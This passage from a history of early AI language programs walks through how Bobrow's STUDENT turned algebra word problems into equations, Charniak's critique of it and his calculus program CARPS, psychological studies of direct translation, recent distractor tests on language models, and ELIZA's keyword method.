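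QA2 reduced the waste by starting from the denial of the question and fetching only facts that could combine with it or with something already derived from it. This helps less as the store of facts grows. In Green and Raphael's example, a monkey must push a box under some hanging bananas and climb onto it. A program with a fair number of facts about monkeys would also have stored that the monkey can climb off the box, scratch its head and go to sleep, and it would have to avoid pursuing these.

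In *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*, Cordell Green tested an improved version, QA3, on SIR's own material. In two hours at a teletype he entered all the facts that Raphael had typed into SIR or written into its programs, and QA3 answered nearly all of the same questions. This is good evidence that a general method could replace SIR's collection of special programs. But Green cautioned that success on these old test problems did not necessarily indicate how the program would do on practical ones. QA3 took between a few seconds and a few minutes per question, and could typically store only a few hundred clauses during a proof.

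The questions that Green skipped depended on what Raphael called the exception principle, which let SIR use a specific fact over a general one. If every person has two hands and Tom has one, SIR could use the fact about Tom. In ordinary logic the two statements contradict each other, so someone would have to rewrite the general rule to exclude Tom, and again for each new exception.

Green thought it might still be best to design the data and search programs specially for a small set of questions known in advance, as the builders of BASEBALL and SAD SAM had done. Unlike those earlier programs, the logic programs also required users to type formulas, until L. Stephen Coles added a translator from a subset of English into logic.

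Simmons's group at the System Development Corporation tried to combine reading and deduction. Their earlier program SYNTHEX, as Bobrow noted, could not deduce an answer from two separate sentences, but its successor Protosynthex III could. Schwarcz, Burger and Simmons illustrated it in their 1970 paper *A Deductive Question-Answerer for Natural Language Inference* with a sentence stating that Napoleon commanded the French army, which lost the battle of Waterloo. The program parsed this into groups of three, such as (army, lost, battle). It was then asked which person lost the battle. Only the army is described as losing, but the program also had a rule that whoever leads a group that loses has lost, and an entry making "commanded" a kind of "led". It therefore searched for a person who led a group that lost the battle, and found Napoleon.

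To save effort, Protosynthex III pursued only combinations that fit a list of possible events, such as a person leading a group. Schwarcz and colleagues tried it on fifteen questions picked at random from a volume of *Compton's Encyclopedia*. It could not answer all of them, and they had slightly reworded the text for the two successes they described in detail so that a simpler grammar could parse it. The program also had no way to represent "not", so it could never answer a question with "no".

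## How did STUDENT turn a word problem into equations?

The logic programs that followed SIR could draw conclusions about any subject, but they spent much of their computation on combinations of facts that produced nothing useful. Daniel Bobrow avoided this problem by choosing algebra word problems, which a standard procedure can solve once they are written as equations. The hard part is translating the English into equations.

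Bobrow also thought a manageable part of English would be enough to state many kinds of algebra problem, and school textbooks offered a large supply of them. He started by analysing eighty word problems by hand, as he reported in *Computer Formulation and Solution of Algebra Problems Given in a Restricted English*. He wrote his first trial programs in the string-handling language COMIT. He then found that LISP would be much more convenient for general work, but that a combination would be better than either. So he wrote METEOR, a version of COMIT that ran inside LISP, and used it with LISP in STUDENT.

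The finished system had two programs. REMEMBER accepted what Bobrow called global information, facts that might be useful in any problem, such as "distance equals speed times time." STUDENT solved the problems and kept nothing from one problem to the next.

### Gas for a trip from Boston to New York

*CARPS, A Program Which Solves Calculus Word Problems* (Charniak, 1968) follows one problem all the way through STUDENT. Marvin Minsky, who supervised Bobrow's thesis, used the same problem to describe STUDENT in an interview for Web of Stories. Its first sentence gives the gas consumption of "my car" as 15 miles per gallon. The next begins "If the distance between Boston and New York is 250 miles" and asks how many gallons of gas a trip between them uses.

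STUDENT began with a set of substitutions that was the same for every problem. For example, it changed "twice" to "2 times" and "is equal to" to "is". This reduced the number of wordings that the later stages had to handle. None of the substitutions applied to the gas problem.

Next the program looked up each word and tagged those that had a special role. It tagged "is" as a verb, "of" as an operator (a word that may stand for an arithmetic operation), "what" as a question word, and full stops and question marks as ends of sentences. Words such as "gas", "trip" and "Boston" got no tag. Unlike BASEBALL, STUDENT did not need to distinguish nouns from adjectives, because it would treat whole phrases as names of quantities.

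The program then split long sentences into kernel sentences, the simple sentences that it could turn into equations. It did this by pattern matching. The pattern that fit the gas question was:

```
IF   (any words)   ,   (one question word)   (any words)
```

The first gap matched everything from "the distance" to "250 miles". "What" filled the place for the question word, and the last gap matched the rest. The METEOR rule also contained instructions for rebuilding the sentence from these pieces. STUDENT dropped "if" and replaced the comma with a full stop, which produced a statement about the distance and a separate question about the gas.

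The conversion to equations depended mainly on the word "is". STUDENT replaced it with an equals sign and treated the phrase on each side as a quantity. If a phrase contained no operators, the whole string of words became the name of one variable, apart from "a" and "the", which the program deleted. For the question, STUDENT made up a new variable and set it equal to the quantity that the user wanted. Written in ordinary notation, the three equations were:

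```
GAS CONSUMPTION OF MY CAR = (15 × MILES) / (1 × GALLONS)

DISTANCE BETWEEN BOSTON AND NEW YORK = 250 × MILES

X00001 = NUMBER OF GALLONS OF GAS USED
         ON TRIP BETWEEN NEW YORK AND BOSTON
```

These equations have no solution as they stand, because nothing connects the gas with the distance. STUDENT therefore looked for relevant global information. REMEMBER had filed each stored equation under the first word of each of its variables, ignoring the words "number of". STUDENT looked up the first words of the variables in the problem in the same way and found two relations:

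```
DISTANCE = SPEED × TIME
DISTANCE = GAS CONSUMPTION × NUMBER OF GALLONS OF GAS USED
```

Only the relation with gas consumption was useful. STUDENT had found the other one because it also begins with "distance".

The stored relations used general names, such as DISTANCE, while the problem used longer ones. The program had to link them before it could calculate anything. It printed three assumptions:

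- DISTANCE is equal to DISTANCE BETWEEN BOSTON AND NEW YORK.
- GAS CONSUMPTION is equal to GAS CONSUMPTION OF MY CAR.
- NUMBER OF GALLONS OF GAS USED is equal to the longer phrase about the trip.

With these added, the equations reduce to 250 miles = 15 miles per gallon × the number of gallons. STUDENT divided 250 by 15 and printed 16.66 gallons. Like BASEBALL's specification list, the assumptions were printed, so a user could check how the program had read the English.

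### When two phrases name the same quantity

STUDENT at first treated any two phrases that differed by even one word as names for different quantities. If it could not solve the equations, it used two rules Bobrow had given it to look for slightly different phrases that might name the same quantity.

One rule linked a phrase to an earlier, longer phrase that contained it as an unbroken run of words. Someone who has mentioned "the length of a rectangle", for example, will often call it "the length" afterwards. STUDENT added stored relations to the problem last, so their short names counted as later phrases, and the rule linked GAS CONSUMPTION to GAS CONSUMPTION OF MY CAR.

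The other rule dealt with pronouns. If a phrase contained a pronoun, STUDENT checked whether replacing the pronoun with other words would produce a phrase already in the problem. In Charniak's example, replacing "they" with "the Russians" turns "the number of guns they have" into "the number of guns the Russians have", so the program treated the two phrases as one variable without having to work out separately who "they" were.

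Neither rule used the meaning of the words. Bobrow had STUDENT report the links as assumptions, and it made them only after failing to solve the problem without them.

### Which operation comes first

Bobrow's problem about a man named Tom has more arithmetic in its wording than the gas problem. The number of customers Tom gets is "twice the square of 20 per cent ...". He runs 45 advertisements, and the task is to find how many customers he gets.

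The fixed substitutions turned "twice" into "2 times", "per cent" into a single word, and "square of" into "square". The "if" pattern separated the question from the rest. Another pattern matched a comma followed by "and" and divided the rest there into two statements. STUDENT now had three kernel sentences, one of which still contained a string of operators.

Bobrow ranked the operators by level. "Plus", "minus" and "percent" were at level 2, "times", "divided by" and "square" at level 1, and "of" at level 0. STUDENT searched a phrase from left to right for an operator at level 2, then level 1, then level 0. It carried out the instruction attached to the first operator it found, which usually split the phrase in two, and then searched the pieces in the same way. In "3 plus 4 times a number", it would split at "plus" first and keep "4 times a number" as one piece, so multiplication comes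 before addition, as in school arithmetic.

For Tom's customers the steps were as follows, where A stands for "the number of advertisements he runs":

```
Start               2 times the square 20 percent of A
percent (level 2)   2 times the square 0.2 of A
times   (level 1)   2 × (the square 0.2 of A)
square  (level 1)   2 × (0.2 of A)²
of      (level 0)   2 × (0.2 × A)²
```

Twenty percent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice that is 162, which was STUDENT's answer. The English could also mean squaring the 20 percent before applying it to the advertisements, which would give 2 × 0.04 × 45, or 3.6 customers. STUDENT did not produce this reading because "square" had a higher level than "of" and so applied to everything after it.

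The word "of" only sometimes means multiplication, so STUDENT checked what came directly before it. If that was a number, as in "0.2 of A", the program treated "of" as "times". Otherwise, as in "the number of advertisements", it dropped the operator tag and left "of" as part of the variable's name.

### Equations without "is"

Many sentences in word problems state an equality with a verb other than "is", and Bobrow wrote patterns for the most common of these. One matched a subject, a verb, a number and a unit, so STUDENT treated "Mary has 3 guppies" as meaning that the number of guppies Mary has is 3. Another covered comparisons, turning "Tom has twice as many fish as Mary has guppies" into an equation between the number of fish Tom has and 2 times the number of guppies Mary has. The program needed no definition of "has", and any other verb would have worked in the same position. To show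 this, Bobrow made up a sentence about witches who brew magic potions.

Some sentences supply only part of an equation. In one problem, a number is multiplied by 6, "this product" is increased by 44, and "this result" is 68. The sentence about multiplying gives only the expression 6 × NUMBER, which STUDENT stored temporarily. When it reached a phrase containing "this", it replaced the whole phrase with the stored expression, whether the next word was "product" or "result". The three statements produced a single equation, 6 × NUMBER + 44 = 68, and the answer 4.

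If temporary storage was empty, STUDENT took a phrase containing "this" to mean the left side of the last equation. In Bobrow's example, a radio costs 69.70 dollars, and "this price" is 15 percent less than the marked price. STUDENT treated "this price" as the price of the radio and calculated a marked price of 82 dollars.

STUDENT treated units such as dollars and miles as special variables that, unlike others, could appear in an answer. In one problem, a span is 9 inches, a fathom is 6 feet, and the user wants to know how many spans make a fathom. STUDENT used the stored fact that a foot is 12 inches to get the answer, 8 spans. Bobrow had to add a rule that when a question names a unit, the answer must use that unit, because otherwise STUDENT would have replied that 1 fathom is 1 fathom.

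### Typing in global information

A user added to the global information by typing sentences to REMEMBER, each in one of seven fixed forms. Six of Bobrow's examples show what these sentences could do.

| Sentence typed | Effect on STUDENT |
|---|---|
| Distance equals speed times time | Adds an equation that it can fetch if a problem needs one |
| Times is an operator of level 1 | Gives "times" its tag and its level |
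| Bill is a person | Tags "Bill" as a person, which matters in problems about ages |
| Feet is the plural of foot | Lets it treat "1 foot" and "6 feet" as having the same unit |
| One half always means 0.5 | Makes this substitution in every problem |
| Two numbers sometimes means one number and the other number | Makes this substitution only if it cannot solve the problem otherwise |

The sentences with "always means" and "sometimes means" added new pattern-matching rules to STUDENT, so the user could extend the English it accepted without reprogramming it. SIR had not allowed this.

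The order in which someone typed "always" rules mattered because STUDENT tried the newest one first. If they typed that "one" always means 1 and then that "one half" always means 0.5, both rules worked. In the opposite order, STUDENT would change "one half" to "1 half" before it reached the "one half" rule, so that rule would never apply.

### Idioms, and asking for help

Bobrow called the "sometimes" substitutions idioms. He made them optional because a phrase may need its definition in one problem and not in another. In one problem, the perimeters of a rectangle and a triangle add up to 24 inches, and the rectangle's perimeter is twice the triangle's. The triangle's perimeter is therefore 8 inches, and finding it doesn't require the definition of a perimeter. STUDENT solved this problem by treating each perimeter as a single variable.

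In another problem, a rectangle's length is 8 inches more than its width, and half of its perimeter is 18 inches. The user wants both the length and the width. STUDENT could not solve the equations at first. It fetched the fact that a foot is 12 inches, assumed that "length" meant the length of the rectangle, and failed again. Then it looked for idioms. It had two definitions of a rectangle's perimeter, one based on length and width and the other on the longest and shortest sides. It tried the one the user had entered most recently, which used length and width. STUDENT replaced "the perimeter of the rectangle" with twice the sum of the length and width, started over with the reworded problem, and found a length of 13 inches and a width of 5.

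If the definitions had been in the other order, STUDENT would have made one more failed attempt before reaching the right one. It made only one such substitution at a time, though it replaced every occurrence of the phrase.

STUDENT also needed an idiom to solve a problem about two consecutive numbers that add up to 111. "The sum of two numbers" contains only one phrase for the two variables, so STUDENT replaced "two numbers" with "one of the numbers and the other number". It also treated "is consecutive to" as "is 1 plus". This gave it two equations with two unknowns, which it could solve.

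If no idiom worked, STUDENT listed the variables in the problem and prompted the user for any other relationships among them. In one of Bobrow's examples, a ship has a gross weight of 20,000 tons and a net weight of 15,000 tons, and the problem is to find the weight of its cargo. STUDENT had no stored relation for this, so the user typed that the weight of a ship's cargo is the difference between the gross weight and the net weight. STUDENT turned that sentence into another equation. It treated "net weight" as the same as "its net weight", and "gross weight" as the same as "gross weight of ship", and answered 5,000 tons.

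This was more interaction than any program described so far had offered. Unlike SIR, STUDENT could not identify exactly what was missing, but the user could look at the list of variables and supply a whole new relationship.

### Problems about ages

Bobrow added special rules for problems about people's ages, because such problems usually leave out the word "age". In "Mary is 24 years old", the quantity is Mary's age, but the sentence names only Mary. STUDENT applied the rules whenever it found "as old as", "years old" or "age" in a problem.

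The main rule depended on a list of words for people. Users had no apostrophe to type, so "Bill's father's uncle" appeared as "Bill s father s uncle". STUDENT added "s age" after every person word that was not already followed by "s". Here that was only "uncle", so the phrase became "Bill s father s uncle s age", the quantity STUDENT needed. It also replaced "their ages" with a list of all the ages in the problem.

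STUDENT also rewrote references to time. It changed "will be" and "was" to "is", and turned "5 years ago" into an instruction to subtract 5 from the age just before it. If a sentence began with a phrase such as "2 years from now", STUDENT applied it to every age in the sentence that had no time phrase of its own.

One problem says that the uncle of Bill's father is twice as old as Bill's father, that in 2 years the father will be 3 times as old as Bill, and that their ages add up to 92. With short names for the three ages, STUDENT's equations amount to:

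```
UNCLE = 2 × FATHER
FATHER + 2 = 3 × (BILL + 2)
BILL + FATHER + UNCLE = 92
```

Bill is 8, his father 28 and the uncle 56.

A well-known puzzle about Mary and Ann required one more rule. Mary is 24, which is double Ann's age at the time when Mary was as old as Ann is now. The question is how old Ann is. Two different dates are tangled together in one sentence. STUDENT replaced "was when" with "was K years ago. K years ago", which split the sentence in two and gave the unknown number of years a name. The equations were then:

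```
MARY = 2 × (ANN − K)
MARY − K = ANN
MARY = 24
```

K is 6, so Ann is 18. Six years ago she was 12, which is half of Mary's current age of 24, and Mary was 18. Bobrow reported that a graduate student took more than five minutes to solve this puzzle and that STUDENT took less than one. He said the graduate student could set up the equations much faster using the same rule. One person and one puzzle are weak evidence about speed, but the example shows that much of the difficulty lay in the wording.

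### How the solver worked

A separate set of LISP routines solved the equations. They took one wanted variable, found an equation containing it, and listed the equation's other unknowns. They tried to use the remaining equations to express those unknowns in terms of the wanted variable, then substituted the results. If the equation was now linear in the wanted variable, meaning it had no squares or higher powers of it, they solved it. If not, they looked for another equation containing the variable.

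Bobrow illustrated this with seven equations, from which the solver had to find x and z:

```
(1)  x + w = 9
(2)  x² − C = D
(3)  C + 3D = 6
(4)  2C − D = 5
(5)  x + 2y = 4
(6)  y² − 3y + 2 = z
(7)  4x − y = 7
```

The solver started with equation 1 but could not solve it, because w appears in no other equation. It then tried equation 2, taking C = 3 from equation 3 and D = 1 from equation 4. This left x² − 3 = 1, which it abandoned because of the square. Equation 5 contains y, which the solver could not get from equation 6, again because of a square. Equation 7 gave y = 4x − 7, and substituting this into equation 5 produced x + 2(4x − 7) = 4, so x = 2.

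To find z, the solver returned to equation 6. It could now work out that y is 1, and with that value substituted, the square no longer mattered. This gave z = 1 − 3 + 2 = 0.

A more standard method for linear equations would put all the coefficients in a table and work through them together. Bobrow chose his own method mainly because a problem might contain an equation like number 6, which is not linear but becomes easy to solve once some of the values are known. In the problem about Tom's customers, for example, the equation squares the number of advertisements, but the problem gives that number as 45.

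### Problems that the design ruled out

STUDENT could not solve a quadratic equation for the unknown that was squared. In one of Bobrow's tests, a table holds 7 apples and some oranges, and the square of the difference between the two numbers is 9, so there are either 4 or 10 oranges. STUDENT correctly converted the English into equations but reported that it was unable to solve them. It gave a different message when it had too few equations. It then asked for more relationships, and when the user had none, it printed that it could not solve the problem.

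Other failures came from misreading the English. STUDENT always split a sentence into two statements at a comma followed by "and", so it turned "Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas, and 4 pears" into "Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas" and "4 pears". To handle commas and "and" properly, it would have needed a much more sophisticated grammar and parser. In "the number of times I went to the movies", it read "times" as multiplication and tried to multiply "the number of" by "I went to the movies". It also read "2 of the boys who passed" as 2 multiplied by the boys who passed. Bobrow thought this last error would be easy to correct by treating "of" as multiplication only after a number smaller than 1.

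A more serious limitation was that STUDENT could use each relation in its global information only once per problem. When it retrieved distance = speed × time, it linked each of the three general names to one particular phrase in the problem. Suppose a train and a plane set out for the same city at different speeds, and the question is how much earlier the plane arrives. A person would write the relation twice, once with the train's speed and time and once with the plane's, but STUDENT could not make a second copy with different names. A user could probably have avoided this by typing both relations into the problem, but the global information was supposed to make that unnecessary.

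The solver had a restriction of its own. If an equation contained several unknowns besides the wanted one, the solver went ahead only if there were at least as many other independent equations containing them. This saved time when the program had fetched relations that turned out to be irrelevant, like distance = speed × time in the gas problem. But it ruled out problems in which an unknown cancels out. Bobrow's example was a tub that spigot A fills in 1 hour and spigot B in 2 hours, where the question is how long they take together. Let V be the volume of the tub, a and b the rates of the two spigots, and t the time:

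```
V = a × 1
V = b × 2
V = (a + b) × t
```

The equation containing t also contains V, a and b, and only two other equations are available for these three unknowns, so the solver would stop there. But those two equations give a = V and b = V/2, and substituting these into the equation containing t gives V = 1½ × V × t. The volume cancels, so t is two thirds of an hour, or 40 minutes.

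## How much of a word problem did STUDENT understand?

Bobrow wrote that STUDENT understood English, by which he meant only the restricted English that the program could take as input. By his definition, a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions based on the information in them. He used the same definition in *A question-answering system for word problems*, a paper about the same program.

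The definition is easy to apply, because anyone at a terminal can see whether the program answers without having to decide whether a machine can think. But it is also easy to meet. The subset is whatever sentences the program accepts, so any program that reads anything meets the first half of the definition. A program that could read only "What is 2 plus 3?", with any two numbers in place of 2 and 3, would meet all of it. Bobrow was aiming at a "non-trivial subset" of English, but the definition sets no minimum size. It also doesn't require the answers to be right, or the program to have any information about the things in the sentences. STUDENT could calculate how many fish Tom had from the number of Mary's guppies with no record that a guppy is a fish.

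### Twenty solved problems

An appendix to the thesis reproduces the program's printout for at least twenty problems it solved. In one of the longer ones, a Russian army unit has 6 times as many reserves as uniformed soldiers. Each reserve is paid 50 dollars a month and each soldier 150 dollars, for a monthly total of 45,000 dollars. STUDENT found 100 soldiers and 600 reserves. To do so, it had to connect "this latter amount" in one sentence to the soldiers' pay in the sentence before.

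These are all successes, so they don't show how often the program failed. Bobrow took problems from first-year high school textbooks and reworded some of them in English that STUDENT could read. He therefore did part of the interpreting himself, though it's hard to judge how much without the original wording.

Bobrow's comparison with people has a similar weakness. He reported that STUDENT answered most of the questions it could handle at least as fast as people working on the same problems, though he reminded readers of the speed of the computer, an IBM 7094. The comparison leaves out the problems that a person could solve and STUDENT couldn't.

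Bobrow ended his thesis by judging STUDENT by the four criteria he had applied to BASEBALL, SAD SAM and SIR. On one of these, extent of understanding, he thought STUDENT's main advance was in connecting sentences. The other programs analysed each sentence separately, without linking the grammar of one to the next. In a word problem, "they" or "this result" can't be understood without the earlier sentences, so STUDENT had to use those too.

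STUDENT could express only a narrow range of meanings, using one relationship, equality, and five basic arithmetic functions. But a user could put one function inside another, as in "twice the square of 20 per cent of the number", and Bobrow considered this richer than what SAD SAM or SIR allowed. The program could deduce only numbers that satisfied a set of equations. A general logic program could in principle deduce more, but Bobrow expected it to be much less efficient at this kind of problem if it had to start from the axioms of arithmetic.

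He rated STUDENT as easier to extend than the others, because a user could add new substitutions by typing them in. Adding a new kind of relationship still required more programming. The equation solver was a separate package, so a better one could take its place.

On the third criterion, Bobrow wrote that users needed little or no knowledge of the program's internal structure, but he then listed some things they did need to know. They had to use the same phrase for a quantity every time, apart from small differences that STUDENT allowed for, and the program would not recognize more than one variation on a phrase. His rating seems generous, because ordinary writers vary their phrases without thinking about it.

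Bobrow answered that interaction, his fourth criterion, would make up for such mistakes. STUDENT reported when it did not recognize the form of a sentence and prompted users for missing relationships. Users could watch the assumptions it printed, stop it, and reword the problem. Bobrow compared this to working with a teaching machine, and thought people would quickly learn to speak "STUDENT's brand of input English". This was practical, but it relied on users learning the program's language.

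Bobrow believed he could extend STUDENT to understand most of the story problems in first-year algebra textbooks without any new techniques. The program already filled the available memory, so he needed a larger computer to add more operators and sentence patterns. He expected STUDENT to still fail on problems that had too much verbiage or depended on facts about the world that a single sentence could not express. He did not estimate how many problems fell into these two groups.

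Bobrow also thought it would be quite easy to add enough differentiation to the solver to handle calculus problems about rates of change. Four years later Eugene Charniak built a program for those problems, and he analyzed STUDENT in detail to prepare.

### From Boston to Peking

Charniak took most of his ideas from Bobrow and admired how many problems such a small program could solve. One of his criticisms was that STUDENT never analysed the long phrases it used as variable names, such as the one for the gas used on the trip.

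To show the consequences, Charniak changed the last question of the gas problem. The car still gets 15 miles per gallon and the distance between Boston and New York is still 250 miles, but the user now asks how much gas a trip between Paris and Peking uses. He concluded that STUDENT would have given the same answer, 16.66 gallons.

One can see why by following the matching rule. STUDENT would again have fetched its stored relation between distance, gas consumption and gallons, and linked each short name to the longer phrase that contained it:

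```
DISTANCE
   is inside   DISTANCE BETWEEN BOSTON AND NEW YORK

GAS CONSUMPTION
   is inside   GAS CONSUMPTION OF MY CAR

NUMBER OF GALLONS OF GAS USED
   is inside   NUMBER OF GALLONS OF GAS USED
               ON TRIP BETWEEN PARIS AND PEKING
```

All three links are allowed, so the program divides 250 by 15. It never compares the two long phrases, and the names of the cities don't affect the calculation. The same was true of the original problem, which STUDENT got right because whoever wrote it had given the distance for the same trip.

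The correct response to the changed question is to ask how far it is from Paris to Peking. STUDENT could request missing information, but only if the equations had no solution, and these had one. In Bobrow's defence, the program printed its assumptions, so a careful user could see that it had used the distance to New York for a trip to Peking. But that left the user to do the part of the work that required understanding the problem.

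STUDENT seems to meet Bobrow's definition here, since it accepted the sentences and based its answer on numbers in them. One could object that the answer was not really based on information in the problem, because the problem has no information about that trip. But then the definition needs some account of which information bears on which question, and this is most of what people ordinarily mean by understanding a problem.

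The same rule could link phrases that mean different things, such as "street" and "street light". It also could not link "the pile's volume" to "the volume of the pile", which mean the same thing, because neither phrase contains the other.

Charniak thought two other features limited how far STUDENT's approach would carry over to other subjects. The first was that the program needed only one method of solution, because every algebra word problem became a set of linear equations. The second, which he considered more serious, was that each simple sentence had to produce exactly one complete equation, apart from expressions held over for a later phrase such as "this sum". Algebra problems mostly fit this scheme, so Bobrow had not needed any other way to store information. But a calculus problem may include facts that are not equations, such as that a ship is travelling east or that water is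 flowing into a conical funnel, and a reader has to remember them.

Charniak also listed as problems that STUDENT covered little English grammar, with no dependent clauses, and had little knowledge about the world. He thought Bobrow had probably left these problems, and the handling of phrases, unsolved because the program already filled the computer's memory and could work without solving them.

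### A program for ladders and ships

CARPS, short for Calculus Rate Problem Solver, kept STUDENT's overall plan but stored the information about each object in a tree, which Charniak called a structure. The object's name was at the top and its properties were underneath. Several sentences could add to the same tree.

In Charniak's introductory example, a ship is 30 miles south of point O and travelling west at 25 miles per hour, and the user asks how fast its distance from O is increasing. CARPS split the first sentence into three simple ones, about the ship's position, its direction and its speed. Together these produced one tree:

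```
SHIP
   position:   30 miles, south, measured from O
   velocity:   25 miles per hour, west
```

South and west are at right angles, so after t hours the distance from O, in miles, is:

```
√(30² + (25t)²) = √(900 + 625t²)
```

The rate of change of this distance is 625t / √(900 + 625t²), which is zero when t is zero. CARPS took 41 seconds to print 0. The answer is correct, because at that moment the ship is moving neither toward O nor away from it.

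The trees also helped CARPS interpret short phrases. One problem mentions a conical filter and later says only that "the altitude" is 10 inches. CARPS had a stored entry for cones that listed an altitude and a base with a radius, so the word "conical" had already put an altitude on the filter's tree. When the program reached the word "altitude", it found the altitude on the tree and stored the 10 inches there. STUDENT could have connected "the altitude" to the filter only if the problem contained a longer phrase with that word in it.

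Charniak listed 14 problems that CARPS had solved. Most came from calculus textbooks, and he noted every change he made to the wording. In one, he had to rename a ship called A because the program deleted the word "a" wherever it found it. He left others unchanged. CARPS could also solve two quite differently worded versions of a problem about the shadow of a man near a street light. Charniak believed that his program generally needed less rewording than STUDENT had, but his list, like Bobrow's, contains only successes.

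Charniak acknowledged that CARPS still depended on key words to choose its method. When it read the word "conical", it retrieved the formula for the volume of a cone and the rule that the water in a cone has the same proportions as the cone itself. It did not work out this rule from the shapes. Charniak would have preferred a program that could find such relationships and propose its own method of solution, and he thought this would require a separate program for geometry.

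Like STUDENT, CARPS read sentences by trying one pattern after another until one fit. Charniak suggested reading from left to right instead, so that the program could use the meaning of the beginning of a sentence to analyse the rest.

The biggest difficulty was common sense. Charniak gave CARPS a problem about a 20-foot ladder leaning against a house, with its foot 12 feet from the house and "moving away at the rate 2 ft per sec". To his surprise, the program could not solve it. CARPS required a direction for every velocity, and the problem didn't give one. People can infer the direction because they know how ladders slip, but CARPS could solve the problem once the text said "moving away from the house".

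Two other problems show how much can depend on such knowledge. In one, a cable pulls in a barge whose deck is 10 feet below the level of a dock, and the barge is "24 ft from" the dock. In the other, a boy flies a kite at a height of 150 feet, and the kite is "250 ft from him". Almost everyone measures the 24 feet horizontally but the 250 feet diagonally. Charniak explained the difference by pointing out that a dock extends down to the level of the boat, while a kite has nothing underneath it.

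The answer depends on which distance the 250 feet measures. The kite moves horizontally away from the boy at 20 feet per second, and the problem is to find how fast the string is running out. If the 250 feet is the diagonal, the kite is 200 feet away along the ground, and the string runs out at 20 × 200/250, or 16 feet per second. If the 250 feet is along the ground, the string is about 292 feet long and runs out at about 17 feet per second. The grammar of "from" doesn't determine which reading is right.

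Differentiation was the easy part to add, as Bobrow had expected. Charniak used routines that his supervisor, Joel Moses, had already written. But Charniak had no plan for how a program should store what people know about docks, kites and gravity, though he was sure it would need a great deal of this knowledge, both for calculus and for understanding English in general.

### Do people translate word by word?

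Near the end of his thesis, Bobrow suggested that STUDENT might predict how people behave when solving algebra problems, and that someone could test this. Jeffery Paige and Herbert Simon did something close to it in *Cognitive Processes in Solving Algebra Word Problems* (1966). Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and the psychology of problem solving, was among the people Bobrow had thanked for discussing the work with him.

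Paige and Simon had people think aloud while they solved word problems, and compared what they said with the way a program like STUDENT would proceed. Such a program uses what psychologists call direct translation, turning the phrases into equations one after another without forming a picture of the situation. Loftus (1970), in *An Analysis of the Structural Variables That Determine Problem-Solving Difficulty*, explained that researchers make such comparisons because a program that goes through the same steps as a person can be treated as a theory of how the person solves the problem. Loftus also described other psychologists' objections that an experimenter's tone of voice or facial expression may influence what people say, and that the usual statistical tests often do not apply.

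Some of the problems that Paige and Simon used were physically impossible. In one, somebody saws a board into two pieces. One piece is two thirds as long as the whole board, and the second piece is 4 feet longer than the first. This cannot happen, because the second piece can only be the remaining third. The equations do have a solution, however. If x is the length of the board in feet, then:

```
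x = ⅔x + (⅔x + 4)
x = −12
```

A program that only translated and solved would report a board of minus 12 feet.

Some people wrote down the equations as the text gave them and, much as the program would, did not notice anything wrong. Others noticed that the board was impossible. Still others misread the problem without realizing it and took the first piece to be the longer one, which made the board possible. Direct translation would not produce that mistake, because correcting the text in this way requires some idea of what a sawn board is like.

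So direct translation was a fair description of how some people worked, but a poor one for others. The people who noticed that a problem was impossible were checking its words against a picture of the object. STUDENT had no such picture and treated a length like any other variable, so it could accept a negative one.

Later research found that people do not always need equations to solve word problems. Koedinger and Nathan (2004) found that high school students did better on simple algebra problems written as stories than on the same problems written as equations, and noted that teachers and researchers had generally assumed the opposite. Many of the students reasoned informally, for example by starting from the final amount and undoing each step, and so skipped the translation into equations that STUDENT was built to do.

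### The same test for language models

Charniak's method was to change a problem slightly and see whether the answer changed as it should. Researchers now use similar tests on language models, the programs behind current chatbots. These models learn from very large amounts of text and have no fixed list of sentence patterns. Two well-known tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, which much stronger models have since replaced.

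*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school arithmetic problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. Language models tended to score lower when only the numbers changed. The researchers then added statements that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. These additions reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering, lost 17.5 percentage points.

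Bobrow had expected this kind of extra verbiage to defeat his own program, though in a different way. STUDENT probably could not have read the sentence about the small kiwis. If it could read a sentence, an irrelevant number in it would usually have done no harm, because the solver used only equations containing a variable it needed.

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Meghana Rajeev and colleagues followed mathematics problems with text that did not even sound relevant, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. These additions made DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that also reasons at length, at least three times as likely to give a wrong answer.

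## How did PARRY decide what to say?

Bobrow and Charniak could judge their programs by whether the answers were right. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, published in 1966, only had to keep a conversation going, whatever a person typed, so its replies could not be judged right or wrong. PARRY had the same task five years later, and people have compared the two ever since.

### ELIZA: keywords and reused words

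ELIZA took its rules from a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, made it imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each sentence for the script's keywords. Some keywords had a rank, and ELIZA chose the highest-ranked one it found. It then used that keyword's rules to break the sentence into pieces and put some of them into a ready-made reply.

*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) prints a conversation in which the user types "your foot itches". ELIZA first changed "your" to "my", then split the sentence into whatever came before "my", the word itself, and whatever came after. The script had four replies for this pattern, all reusing the last piece, and ELIZA printed "Why are you concerned over my foot itches". The reply is ungrammatical because its template needs a noun, such as "foot", and ELIZA could not tell a noun from a clause. It had no record of what any word means.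 The method works much better when the words happen to fit, as when ELIZA answered "I want a pony" with "What would it mean to you if you got a pony".

For decades most people knew ELIZA only through copies. In 2021 Jeff Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Shrager and others repaired it, and in December 2024 they ran it on a simulated IBM 7094. With the script from the 1966 paper, it reproduced the paper's best-known conversation except in two places. The code lacks some features that the paper describes, so it is probably not exactly the published version. It does have a complete "teaching" mode, which Weizenbaum had mentioned in a single sentence and which lets a user add or change rules during a conversation. The program also crashes on input such as "you are 999 today", because the underlying software treats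 the number as a location in memory.

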